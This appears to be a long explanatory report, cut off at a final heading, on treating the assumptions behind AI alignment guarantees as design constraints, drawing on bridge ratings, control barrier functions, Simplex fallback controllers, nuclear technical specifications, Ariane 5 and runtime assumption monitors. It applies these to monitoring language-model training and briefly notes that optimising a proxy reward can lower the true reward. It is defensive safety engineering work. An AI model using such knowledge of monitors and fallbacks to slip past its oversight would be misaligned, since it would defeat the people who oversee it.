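# Turning the failure conditions of alignment theories into design constraints on AI systems

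## What a conditional guarantee promises

A conditional guarantee is a claim that a system will behave in a certain way as long as certain conditions hold. Most mathematical results about the safety of artificial intelligence (AI) have this form. So do many ordinary guarantees in engineering, such as a bridge's load rating, which is the vehicle weight the bridge can carry safely. An engineer calculates it from the bridge's design and present condition. FHWA's *Bridge Load Rating and Posting* (2018), a guide from the US Federal Highway Administration, gives the example of a county bridge that can carry a 38-ton semi-trailer regularly and a 64-ton one at most. A typical semi-trailer may legally weigh 36 tons, so a driver who obeys the law can cross without worrying about the weight.

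Owners of some modern bridges may take the load rating straight from the original design. *Assigned Load Ratings* (Lwin, 2011) lists five conditions for doing so. The designers must have used modern methods and design loads. The builders must have followed the plans. Neither the traffic loads nor the structure can have changed since then in a way that could bring the rating below the design load. An engineer must have checked that legal and specially permitted trucks do not strain the bridge more than the design load would. The calculations must be on file. If any of these conditions stops holding, the owner has to rate the bridge by another method.

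### Why results about alignment have conditions

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems act according to human intentions or values. Tests can reveal failures to do this, but they cannot establish that no failures remain. Alignment theory tries to go further by proving or arguing what a given way of training or supervising a system will achieve. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory about large language models, describes such work as an attempt to prove whether safe alignment is mathematically achievable.

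The results have conditions because the unconditional versions are out of reach. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, collects the reasons. Deciding whether a feed-forward neural network has some alignment property on every possible input is NP-hard, so no known method stays fast as the network grows. For a system powerful enough to run any program, the question is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer it in every case. Observing the system for a limited time does not settle the question either if the range of possible inputs is unbounded. These are worst cases, and Großmann accepts that narrow, well-specified objectives are achievable under restricted conditions. To prove something useful, theorists therefore have to restrict the problem, and those restrictions become the conditions of the result.

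Some conditions are about people. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, point out that training on human feedback depends on raters who can recognise good work. AI debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge, depends on truth being easier to argue for than falsehood.

### Policies, rewards and frontier models

Much of alignment theory is about policies. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each possible action in each possible situation, or state. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) explains that a language model is a policy. The state is the text so far, the actions are the tokens (words or pieces of words) that could come next, and the model outputs a probability for each one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) uses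 a coarser description, in which the state is the whole prompt and the action is the whole response.

Reinforcement learning improves a policy by trial and error. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes the basic loop. At each step the learner observes the state, takes an action chosen by its policy, and receives a new state and a numerical reward. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. With a language model, a scoring program rates each response, and training makes highly rated kinds of response more likely. The scoring program is often a reward model, a second neural network trained on people's choices between pairs of responses.

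The reward is usually a proxy reward, a measurable score that stands in for what the designers want. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Alignment via Generalization*, illustrate the gap with a self-driving car that learns by imitating people. The designers want safe and comfortable driving, which nobody knows how to write as a formula, so they score the car on how well it predicts what human drivers did. Suppose one version of the software predicts slightly better than another on wide roads but much worse in emergencies. Because emergencies are rare, its average score may be higher even though it is a far more dangerous driver. Optimising a proxy can even lower the true reward unless strong conditions hold, a result Großmann credits to a 2022 proof by Skalse and colleagues.

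A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day. Dung and Mai describe how developers usually train one. A neural network picks up most of its abilities in pretraining, on very large amounts of data. Developers then apply supervised fine-tuning on examples of good responses, followed by reinforcement learning from human feedback. They also use reinforcement learning to teach reasoning, rewarding correct final answers. Proving anything about the finished network directly is difficult, so proofs usually concern a simplified mathematical description of it or of its training.

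### From a proof to a real system

Engineers who work on cars, robots and other software-controlled machines are familiar with this gap between the proof and the product. *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin, 2025) surveys 104 papers from their field, collects 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees, and sets out definitions that also apply to AI training.

A model, m, is a mathematical description of a system, such as the equations of a car's motion. An abstract guarantee, Ĝ, is a property of m together with x, the material engineers used to build and check the model, such as training data or calibration logs. A proof or computation can establish Ĝ without any test of the real system. An operational guarantee, G, is a statement about the real system w in its real environment e that some observation could show to be false. An assumption, A, is a statement about all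 four together, u = (w, e, m, x), that could turn out either true or false. Li and colleagues left out assumptions such as "the environment behaves reasonably" because nothing would count as violating them.

Their formula joins the three:

(m, x ⊨ Ĝ) ∧ (u ⊨ A) ⇒ (w, e ⊨ G)

The symbol ⊨ means "satisfies", ∧ means "and", and ⇒ means "implies". The formula means that if the model satisfies the abstract guarantee and the assumption holds, then the real system satisfies the operational guarantee. In the bridge example, the design calculation provides the abstract guarantee that a structure of these dimensions and materials can carry the design load. The operational guarantee is that this bridge will carry today's traffic. Lwin's condition that the builders followed the plans is part of the assumption, because the calculation applies to the real bridge only if its concrete and steel match the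 drawings.

Li and colleagues give "no distribution shift" as an example of an assumption. It requires the data a system receives in use to follow the same statistical distribution as its training and calibration data. The assumption can be true, and statistical tests can show it to be false. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua mention a cow detector trained and tested on pictures of cows in grassy fields. It may have learned to rely on the grass, and so miss a cow on sand. Its accuracy figure is still correct for grassy fields, but nobody can rely on that figure for beaches.

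A guarantee is a claim about a system's behaviour that someone has proved, or argued from evidence, under stated assumptions. Its domain of validity is the set of situations where all those assumptions hold.

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's theory has a guarantee of this kind for alignment. It replaces the single proxy with a large population of specific requirements, each with its own test data and its own limit on the acceptable loss (an error score from 0 to 1). The guarantee concerns whether a trained model also meets requirements it has never seen. Suppose an evaluator draws 120 fresh requirements at random and tests the model on 35 fresh examples of each. By their theorem, a model that exceeds the limit by more than 0.1 on over 5% of the requirements in the population has at most a 5% chance of passing all 120 tests.

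The assumptions are demanding. The evaluator has to draw the requirements independently and must not use the results to choose or adjust the model. Above all, the population of requirements has to capture what people want from the system, and Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua leave open how to construct such a population. If nobody thought to include a requirement, 120 passes are no evidence about it. Dung and Mai similarly argue that a formal definition of safety may be too narrow, so a provably safe system could still cause a catastrophe.

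### Success, failure and what nobody has proved

The situations a method might face fall into three regions. In the first, the assumptions hold and the guarantee applies. In the second, someone has shown that the method fails or can fail, and a condition that puts a system there is called a failure condition. For example, theorists have shown that a penalty for drifting from the original model can fail when errors in the reward are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an overestimate falls slowly as its size grows. In the third, the unproved region, nobody has shown whether the method succeeds or fails.

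A footbridge in London passed through all three in one test. *Failure tests on concrete bridges* (Bagge, Popescu and Elfgren, 2017) describes how engineers built the South Bank Bridge for the Festival of Britain and loaded it until it collapsed in 1952. Its design load was 4.79 kilonewtons per square metre (100 pounds per square foot). A crane added weights to one span, which gave way at 2.5 times that load, or about 12 kilonewtons per square metre. The design calculations covered the bridge only up to 4.79, so between that load and about 12 it was outside its design's domain of validity but still standing.

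Even so, the unproved region may be unsafe. Bagge and colleagues reviewed 40 such tests on concrete bridges and found that calculations generally underestimated the bridges' strength. Yet in almost a third of the tests, the bridge failed in a way the engineers had not expected, mostly in shear when they had predicted bending. An engineer who estimates a bridge's strength well may therefore still watch for the wrong signs of failure.

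When a condition fails, it often makes sense to redo the analysis. In an example from FHWA, an inspector finds that one member of a truss bridge has lost 15% of its cross-section to corrosion at a critical point. A consultant reanalyses the bridge and concludes that it can safely carry only 0.85 times the weight of the loaded grain carts that farmers pull across it at harvest. The county restricts the carts but, based on the new analysis, lets ordinary trucks keep crossing.

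Automatic verification can also fail to distinguish an unsafe system from one that hasn't been proved safe. *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2021) studies machines with neural-network controllers. In its notation, a verification result is "true" only if the algorithm has proved safety under the given assumption. The result is "false" otherwise, whether the algorithm found a counterexample, faced too much uncertainty or ran out of time. The paper also proves that a broken assumption predicts danger under two further conditions. Behaviour of the real system that the mathematical model leaves out must be safe with probability at most e₁, and behaviour of the model that the assumption excludes must be safe with probability at most e₂. The chance of safety once the assumption fails is then at most e₁ + e₂. If both are 5%, a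 system outside its assumptions is safe no more than 10% of the time. The South Bank Bridge did not fit this pattern, since it stood at loads well beyond its design.

Dung and Mai use a looser term, "failure mode", for any condition in which a technique has a non-negligible chance of failing to provide safety. By their definition, debate is in a failure mode whenever truth is no easier to argue for than falsehood. This would count as a failure condition only if someone showed that debate does or can fail in that case. The looser term suits a survey of risks, where it is prudent to include every serious doubt, but a designer also needs to know which doubts have been confirmed.

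### Choosing a limit

Li and colleagues call an assumption a "necessary condition" for a guarantee, while Ruchkin and colleagues look for sufficient conditions. These descriptions are compatible, because the condition is necessary for the proof but may not be for safety. The formula only goes from the assumption to the guarantee, so if the assumption fails, the formula no longer establishes the operational guarantee, but the real system may still behave well.

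The difference matters to an engineer who has to pick a limit. Ruchkin and colleagues find sufficient assumptions by dividing the range of possible starting states and model settings into a grid of boxes and trying to verify each one. The boxes where verification succeeds make up the assumption, and any limit inside that set keeps the guarantee. Some of the boxes outside it are dangerous, and others are safe but the software could not verify them. A cautious limit excludes both kinds, though a better analysis may later allow the engineer to relax it without changing the machine. A limit just short of a known failure has much weaker support. If the owners of the South Bank Bridge had allowed loads up to just under 12 kilonewtons per square metre, they would have been relying on one test of one span.

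Caution can produce too many alarms, though. Ruchkin and colleagues imagine a proof that covers only noiseless sensors. Real sensors always have some noise, so a monitor for that assumption would sound the alarm almost constantly and would be nearly useless for predicting danger.

### Keeping a condition true, and checking it

A design constraint is a requirement on how people build, train or use a system, chosen to keep an assumption true. A runtime monitor is a process that runs while the system trains or operates and checks whether the assumption still holds.

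New York City uses both on the Brooklyn-Queens Expressway, an ageing highway that carries 130,000 vehicles a day. As a design constraint, the city cut one stretch from three lanes in each direction to two to reduce the weight on the structure, according to the NYC Department of Transportation's *Brooklyn-Queens Expressway (BQE)*. As monitors, the city installed sensors that track the structure's condition and scales in the roadway that weigh passing trucks. Overweight trucks are fined automatically, which adds a deterrent. Transport Topics' *NYC Expands Crackdown on BQE Overweight Trucks* reported that overweight trucks fell from an average of 7,920 a month to 3,041. That is a large improvement, but the remaining trucks still crossed because a scale can detect a heavy truck but not stop it. NYC DOT's *BQE Central Project*, from late 2026, calls the highway "currently safe" and credits interim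 repairs, the lane reduction and the enforcement together.

Constraints suit conditions that the designer controls, but many conditions are about the environment. *Monitoring Assumptions in Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (Sokolsky, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) argues that nobody can tell whether those conditions hold until the environment is fixed, so engineers should check them once the software is running. The developer of a frontier model faces much the same problem. During training, the developer can cap how far the policy moves from its starting point, or decide what the reward may depend on. After release, the developer has far less control over what people ask the model to do, and has to keep checking whether their requests still resemble the data on which the guarantee is based.

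## Operating envelopes in control engineering

Control engineers design controllers that measure what a machine, such as a car, aircraft or reactor, is doing and adjust its inputs. Guarantees about the machine's behavior apply only under certain conditions, so engineers set an operating envelope, the range of measured conditions in which they allow the machine to run, and add a safeguard that acts before the machine leaves that range.

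### States and safe sets

The state of a machine is the set of numbers that, together with its future inputs, determines what it will do next. For a car driving straight at an obstacle, the state is the distance d to the obstacle and the speed v. The inputs are the brakes and the accelerator.

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two sets of states. The constraint set contains every state that breaks no rule at this moment. The safe set is smaller and contains only states from which the system can go on obeying the rules. For example, a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour is in the constraint set because it has not hit the wall, but it is not in the safe set because no brakes could stop it in time.

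A set of states is forward invariant if a system that starts inside it stays inside it. Safe sets need this property so that an engineer who checks the state once can conclude that the system will remain safe. Invariance depends on both the machine and the controller, which chooses the machine's inputs. For example, a car approaching an obstacle at a given speed and distance may be safe if the driver brakes in time but not if the driver has fallen asleep. The viability kernel is the largest safe set that some controller could keep invariant. A car that is outside the kernel but has not yet hit the obstacle will hit it whatever the controller does.

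Engineers often build a large safe set by expanding a small one. A car at rest in front of an obstacle stays at rest, so the states with zero speed are invariant. They can then add every state from which a known manoeuvre, such as hard braking, brings the car to rest without a collision. A fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop in mid-air, so Hobbs and colleagues suggest starting from a safe circling path instead.

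### The braking margin

Suppose the brakes can slow the car by a metres per second every second. From speed v, it then needs v²/(2a) metres to stop, which leaves a margin of

h = d − v²/(2a).

The safe set consists of the states where h is zero or more. At 20 m/s (72 km/h) with braking of 5 m/s², the car needs 400/10 = 40 m to stop. If the obstacle is 50 m away, the margin is 10 m.

Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, give a general method for constructing such margins. The engineer picks a fallback manoeuvre, works out where it would take the system from its present state, and records how close the system would come to breaking the rule. Here the manoeuvre is hard braking, which would stop the car 10 m short of the obstacle. The car's current distance from the obstacle would be a poor margin on its own, because brakes act on the speed first and on the distance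 only afterwards. A controller that waited for that distance to run out could no longer prevent a collision.

A control barrier function is a margin h for which the controller can always find an input that satisfies

ḣ ≥ −α(h).

Here ḣ is the rate at which h changes, and α is a function that is zero when h is zero and grows as h grows. The simplest choice is α(h) = kh, where k is a positive constant. A large margin may then shrink quickly, a small one only slowly, and a margin of zero not at all. After t seconds the margin is still at least e^(−kt) times its starting value, so it can approach zero but never cross it.

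The mathematician Nagumo showed in the 1940s that, given some smoothness conditions, a set is invariant exactly when h does not fall at the set's boundary. The newer condition applies throughout the set, so the controller can start correcting the system's course before the system reaches the boundary. Ames and colleagues show that, in principle, this does not make the condition harder to satisfy. If any controller can keep a system inside a closed, bounded set with a well-behaved boundary, then h satisfies the newer condition for some choice of α.

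In the braking example, a car that holds its speed loses 20 m of margin per second, so its 10 m would be gone in half a second. Braking at b m/s² slows the loss:

ḣ = −v(1 − b/a).

With k = 1 per second, a margin of 10 m may shrink by at most 10 m per second, so the car has to brake at 2.5 m/s² or more, half its maximum. With k = 2, the margin may shrink by up to 20 m per second, and the car does not have to brake yet. Once the margin reaches zero, both settings require the full 5 m/s². A lower k therefore makes the car brake earlier and more gently.

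Engineers can add this condition to an existing controller as a filter. At each moment, the filter finds the permitted input closest to the one the controller computed. If k is 1 and the controller would hold the speed constant, the filter brakes at 2.5 m/s². If the controller is already braking at 3 m/s², the filter changes nothing.

### Friction as the assumption to watch

All of these figures depend on the deceleration a. On a wet road that allows only 3 m/s², the car needs 400/6 = 66.7 m to stop, so its margin is −16.7 m. It is outside the envelope even though its speed and distance from the obstacle have not changed. Even if it braked as hard as it could from that moment, it would hit the obstacle at 10 m/s.

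A controller that still used the dry-road figure would calculate a margin of 10 m and carry on. Its proof would no longer apply to the real car, because the assumption of 5 m/s² would be false. The sensors track speed and distance because the controller needs them to calculate h. Friction enters the formula only as a constant, so a change in it will go undetected unless someone arranges to measure it.

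*Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (2016) deals with a similar assumption in adaptive cruise control, which holds a chosen speed but slows down to stay a safe distance behind the car in front. The first version of the controller could apply any force at the wheels. In simulation it kept its distance but exceeded typical comfort limits on acceleration. The second version works within a fixed maximum force, because the engine, the brakes and "road conditions" limit the force on a real car. Its safe set is smaller, so that it contains only states from which the car can keep its distance without exceeding that maximum.

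The designer of the braking system has a similar choice. The designer can adopt a design constraint that always assumes a deceleration of 3 m/s². With 50 m of clear road ahead, this limits the car to 17.3 m/s, compared with 22.4 m/s under the dry-road figure. The car is then slower than necessary on most days, and ice could still reduce its braking below 3 m/s². Alternatively, the system can estimate friction while driving and adjust the speed limit. This lets the car go faster on dry roads but relies on the estimate being right and arriving in time.

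Hobbs and colleagues describe a more general version of the cautious option. The engineer adds a disturbance to the model, states the range of values it may take, and looks for a set that stays invariant for every value in that range. The guarantee then holds for any error inside the range, though the envelope is usually smaller.

A system that leaves its envelope can sometimes recover. Ames and colleagues prove that if the controller can also satisfy the barrier condition outside the safe set, it will steer the system back in. The car on the wet road cannot recover, because even full braking only keeps its margin at −16.7 m.

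### A simple controller in reserve

The Simplex architecture lets engineers use a controller that nobody can verify. This complex controller, which might be a neural network or a human pilot, runs the machine in normal conditions. A simple, verified controller can do little except bring the machine to safety. A monitor tracks the machine's state, and switching logic selects which controller's commands reach the machine.

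In Hobbs and colleagues' basic algorithm, the complex controller proposes an input and the software calculates the state it would produce one step later. If that state is in the safe set, the input goes through. Otherwise the simple controller takes over. The safety proof requires only that the simple controller keeps the system in the safe set from anywhere inside it, and that the switching logic blocks any input that would take the system outside it. Because the complex controller plays no part in the proof, engineers can retrain or replace it without verifying the system again.

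That makes the design attractive for machines that contain foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots and many newer robots. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) recommends it as a way to separate capability from authority. The machine uses the foundation model's abilities, but the model's commands take effect only while the conditions for trusting it hold.

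The system must switch to the simple controller while that controller can still succeed. Suppose the car checks its state ten times a second. At 20 m/s each step uses up 2 m of margin, so the software lets the complex controller hold the car's speed for five steps and then brakes with exactly 40 m left. If the sensors and brakes take 0.3 seconds to respond, the car travels another 6 m before it starts to slow, and it hits the obstacle. Engineers therefore put the switching boundary inside the safe set, here with a buffer of at least 6 m.

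A system of this kind saved an F-16 student pilot over Arizona in May 2016. The pilot passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The instructor, watching from another aircraft, radioed three times for the student to recover. At about the time of the third call, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Auto GCAS predicts the path this one recovery manoeuvre would follow and acts when that path, plus a buffer, meets the terrain.

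But if the buffer is too large, the system will interrupt pilots who are in no danger. One pilot told researchers that a single false recovery would probably lead pilots to turn the system off. In a 1995 study to find an acceptable buffer, pilots flew towards the ground at various angles and speeds and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. The designers concluded that an automatic recovery would not be a nuisance if it began less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment.

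The recovery manoeuvre also relies on assumptions. If the navigation system failed, Auto GCAS might roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. The designers therefore prevented Auto GCAS from acting when a subsystem it depends on has failed, and in its requirements they ranked "do no harm" above preventing collisions.

### From safety analysis to operating rules

In nuclear power, US law turns the assumptions of a safety analysis into rules for the people who run the plant. An applicant for a reactor licence must submit a safety analysis report, which includes calculations of what would happen in various accidents. eCFR's *Technical specifications* (the regulation 10 CFR 50.36) requires the licence to include technical specifications based on that analysis. In an example from the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, the analysis uses a maximum coolant pressure of 1,325 psig (pounds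 per square inch above atmospheric pressure), so the specifications limit the pressure to that value.

Safety limits on variables such as pressure protect the physical barriers that keep radioactive material in. If a reactor exceeds a limit, the operator must shut it down, find the cause, and wait for the regulator's permission before restarting. The regulation also requires automatic protective devices to be set so that they correct the problem before the reactor reaches the safety limit, much as the car's switching boundary has to come before the edge of its safe set.

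Limiting conditions for operation are the lowest levels of equipment performance at which the plant may run safely. The regulation gives four criteria for setting them. The second covers any variable, design feature or operating restriction that is a starting condition of an accident analysis, if the accident would threaten one of the barriers. An analysis that starts at 1,325 psig does not establish what would happen from 1,400, so the operator has to stay within the starting conditions even when nothing has gone wrong. A plant that breaks such a condition is not necessarily unsafe, but the analysis no longer shows that it is safe.

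When a nuclear plant does not meet a limiting condition, the operator has to shut down the reactor or take a remedial action that the specifications permit. This response can be milder than the one for a safety limit. *Nuclear Energy Activist Toolkit #5*, a guide from the Union of Concerned Scientists, a US advocacy group, gives the example of emergency diesel generators. With two or more available, the reactor might run indefinitely. With one, it might run for only 7 days, and with none, the operator would have to shut it down within 12 hours. The time limits allow for repairs but stop the plant from running for months with less protection than its analysis assumed.

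Surveillance requirements cover the tests, calibrations and inspections that show whether the plant is meeting these limits and conditions. They matter most for equipment that is normally idle. Without a test, for example, the operator might not discover that a standby generator is broken until an emergency. Part 53 of the same regulations, also in eCFR, likewise ties limiting conditions to the accidents in the safety analysis and requires surveillance.

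The counterpart for automated vehicles is the operational design domain, the set of conditions the developer designed the driving system to work in. It might include motorways in daylight and dry weather, up to a certain speed. When a vehicle leaves its domain, the system should hand over to a human driver or bring the vehicle to a safe stop. Zheng and colleagues list operational design domains, sensor quality and limits on delay among the assumptions that engineers can write down for a learned component.

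Operators can check a pressure limit by reading an instrument. The braking guarantee needs enough friction on the stretch of road the car is on, which "dry weather" describes only loosely. A car on a permitted motorway on a sunny day could still reach a patch of oil. For the domain to protect the guarantee, its developer has to find measurements that show when the car can no longer brake as hard as the analysis assumed.

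*Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes an experiment at the aerospace company Collins in which a neural network used camera images to find the centreline of a runway or taxiway so that an aircraft could steer along it. To provoke errors, the engineers trained one version only on morning images and tested it at four in the afternoon. The main safeguard estimated the aircraft's distance from the centreline using satellite positioning, motion sensors or conventional image processing, and slowed or halted the aircraft if it was heading too far off course. It could do this without detecting that it was afternoon. Slowing down shortened the stopping distance and gave the network time to improve its estimate. In the demonstration, the monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe.

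Cofer asks whether engineers can always find a monitor and a backup that are easier to verify than the learned component. They could in this case because several instruments can independently measure an aircraft's position. Simplex loses much of its advantage when judging a system's output requires another system just as complex.

### Ariane 5, flight 501

The first flight of the European rocket Ariane 5, on 4 June 1996, failed because of an assumption that had been true of Ariane 4. About 40 seconds into the flight sequence, the rocket veered off course, broke up and exploded. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the cause to the inertial reference system, which measures the rocket's orientation and movement. The system's software was almost the same as on Ariane 4.

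One part of that software aligned the unit before launch. On Ariane 4 it kept running for about 40 seconds of flight, so that the crew could restart quickly if they halted the countdown in its last seconds. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and did not need this, but the engineers kept it so that the two rockets would share software. During the flight, the alignment software converted a number related to horizontal velocity into a 16-bit integer, which cannot hold a value above 32,767. The number always fitted on Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast, and the number became too large.

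The engineers had looked for errors of this kind. They found seven variables at risk but protected only four, partly to keep the computer's workload below 80%. They left the other three unprotected because they believed that these values were physically limited or had a large margin of safety. The Board found no evidence that anyone had checked this belief against trajectory data. An outside reviewer was unlikely to notice the assumption, because the project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's specification and the code did not refer to the reasons for leaving the variables unprotected.

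The software did not check at run time whether the number was within its limit before converting it. The computer detected the error once it occurred, but the specification required it to shut down after any such error. Shutting down would have been reasonable after a random hardware fault, since a second unit was ready to take over. However, the second unit ran identical software and had already failed for the same reason about 0.05 seconds earlier. The main computer then interpreted diagnostic data from the failed unit as flight data, and swivelled the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not happened.

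A better monitor would not have saved the Ariane 5 rocket on its own, because the fallback depended on the same false assumption as the system it backed up. The Board recommended switching off the alignment software at lift-off and having sensors keep sending their best estimates after an error. It also recommended that engineers identify every implicit assumption in the flight software and check it against the restrictions on the equipment. Nobody ran a ground test with a simulated Ariane 5 trajectory, which would have exposed the fault.

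### The envelope of a training run

An operating envelope needs a measurable variable, a model of how it changes, a margin before the limit, and a fallback that still works after the system has used up the margin. A language model in training has some of these.

At every training step, developers can record the reward, the length of the model's responses and how far the policy has moved from its starting point. They cannot directly measure whether the model is becoming what they want, since the reward is only a proxy. Reactor operators similarly infer from pressure readings that the barriers are intact. But well-tested physics connects the pressure to the state of the barriers, whereas the link between a language model's reward and its behaviour is often the assumption in doubt. Zheng and colleagues also point out that monitors cannot check every property, because some depend on hidden states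 or future behaviour and others take too long to compute.

The model of how things change is the weakest part. Developers know exactly how the training algorithm adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its outputs, and they can limit the size of each adjustment. But no known equation predicts how those adjustments will change the model's answers to untested requests. Developers therefore have to estimate a margin from experiments, whereas engineers can calculate one for a car. Zheng and colleagues accept such estimates as evidence about when to intervene, but warn that a threshold found by testing is not a formal guarantee.

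Fallbacks are easier for a training run than for most machines. Pausing the run leaves it in a stable state because the weights stop changing. Developers can also restore a checkpoint, a saved copy of earlier weights, whereas a driver cannot return a car to where it was five seconds ago. Restoring a checkpoint does not undo anything the model has already done outside the training run, such as sending a message. The checkpoint must also date from before the problem began, so the delay in noticing a problem matters, as it does in braking. If a fault can go undetected for a week of training, developers need checkpoints more than a week old.

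## Monitoring the assumptions behind a proof

Engineers can sometimes prove that a machine with a neural network in its control system is safe, but the proof depends on assumptions they made at design time. If one of those assumptions fails while the machine is running, the proof no longer applies, and the engineers usually cannot produce a new one in time.

Neural networks are hard to verify because of their size. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) points out that verification tools already struggle with ordinary programs of several thousand lines, whereas modern neural networks typically have millions or billions of neurons. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (2025) describes a partial exception, a monitor that verifies only the states a machine is about to encounter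 and can trigger a fallback before the machine leaves the region where its proof holds. Keeping the original proof and checking whether its assumptions are still true takes less computation.

### Assume-guarantee reasoning

Assume-guarantee reasoning splits one large proof into smaller ones. Each part of the system has a contract with an assumption about the rest of the system and a guarantee about what the part will do if the assumption holds. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes this as a fundamental pattern in writing specifications.

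*Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu, 2018) gives the example of a car that must stop within three seconds when a traffic light turns red. A neural network classifies the camera's image of the light, and the braking system acts on the classification. One engineer can prove, without analyzing the inside of the network, that the car stops in time whenever the network outputs "red". Another can try to show that the network outputs "red" whenever the light is red. If both succeed, the car stops in time at red lights.

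The general rule uses the notation ⟨A, M, P⟩, which means that any system containing the component M and satisfying the assumption A also has the property P. If ⟨A, M, P⟩ is true and N, the rest of the system, satisfies A, then M and N together have the property P. In the example, M is the car and its brakes, N is the camera and network, A is correct classification of red lights, and P is stopping in time.

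Proving that N satisfies A is much harder than the rest, because a tiny change to an image can make a network mistake red for green. The 2018 paper offers a partial solution. Its method groups similar training examples that share a label, then tries to prove that the network gives that label to every input in the region around each group. For a network that advises drones on avoiding collisions, this produced proofs for 177 regions. In 125 of them the proof ruled out every wrong answer, and in the other 52 it ruled out only certain ones. The proofs don't cover inputs outside these regions, so the paper calls for guards that detect such inputs at run time and put the system into a safe mode.

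Contracts also work for language models that act through software tools. In *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026) describe a contract in which a customer-service agent guarantees that refunds stay within an authorised limit, assuming that another service supplies valid authorisation data. Their monitor distinguishes a failed assumption from a broken guarantee, so an operator can tell whether the agent or its environment was at fault.

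### The weakest assumption

An engineer who picks an assumption by hand may make it stricter than necessary. The weakest assumption for a component M and a property P avoids this because an environment N satisfies it exactly when M and N together have P. It therefore rules out only the environments in which the combined system would lack P.

*Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) shows how to compute the weakest assumption for TaxiNet, a 24-layer network that does much the same job as the one in the Collins taxiway experiment. It uses each camera image to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline and the angle of its heading, and a controller uses the two estimates to steer. The aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the centreline, and its heading must stay within 35 degrees of the centreline's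 direction.

The researchers modelled the controller and the aircraft's movement but left out the camera and the network. In the simplest version of the model, the aircraft is in the left, centre or right strip of the taxiway and points left, straight or right. The software lets the network's estimates take any values, however wrong. It marks the states that break a safety rule, then works backwards to mark any others from which the network could no longer prevent a violation. It then removes every estimate that would lead to a marked state. The sequences of estimates that remain are the weakest assumption.

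Suppose the aircraft starts in the centre, pointing straight, and an estimate makes the controller turn right. The aircraft is now in the right strip and pointing right. If it goes straight it will leave the taxiway, and if it turns right again it will exceed the permitted angle, so it has to turn left. The controller turns left for three of the nine possible estimates: "centre, pointing right", "right, pointing straight" and "right, pointing right". The network can therefore be wrong about the position or the heading without putting the aircraft in danger.

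### One assumption, two uses

Păsăreanu and colleagues had to express the assumption in terms of the estimates alone to use it as a runtime monitor, because the aircraft has no direct access to its true position. This can make an assumption stricter, and for some systems it would rule out all behaviour. For TaxiNet it produced a monitor with 7 states, compared with 99 for the model of the controller and aircraft. When distance was divided into 101 intervals instead of three, the monitor had 301 states and the model 92,709, and the computation took 82 seconds on a laptop.

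The monitor aborts the run if it receives an estimate that violates the assumption. It can check this without knowing the aircraft's true position because the starting position and the commands so far determine where the aircraft should be. The guarantee therefore covers any error by the network but not errors in the model of the aircraft. If a flat tyre kept the aircraft from turning as commanded, the monitor could accept a dangerous estimate.

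The assumption can also serve as a specification for the network. For each true state, the researchers extracted the set of acceptable estimates, such as the three above for an aircraft on the right and pointing right. They proved that a network whose estimates always fall within these sets satisfies the weakest assumption. Testers can check the network against the sets one labelled image at a time, without needing a sequence of images. Developers could also use the sets in training, by accepting any estimate in the set instead of requiring the exact position and heading. Păsăreanu and colleagues suggest that this might produce a better network, but they did not try it. Their industrial partner has used the specifications to help work out requirements for the network.

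To find out how often the monitor would intervene, the researchers measured the network's errors on 11,108 images. In the published error rates, the network recognises the centre strip 96% of the time but mistakes the left strip for the centre 68% of the time. A calculation with error rates of this kind confirmed that the monitored aircraft never broke a safety rule. But the chance that the monitor had aborted the run approached 1 as the run got longer, although it rose more slowly when the network was more accurate. An aircraft taxis for only a few minutes, but the same effect is a concern for AI training runs, which can last for months.

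A monitor can also be too strict because the model behind it is inaccurate. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) describes a safety method that normally applies only while a car's behaviour matches a mathematical model. In early experiments, the simulated car differed from the model so often that checking for this match would have disabled the method in most states. The researchers relaxed the check to test only whether the car was still in a state their proof covered.

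### Assumptions nobody can observe directly

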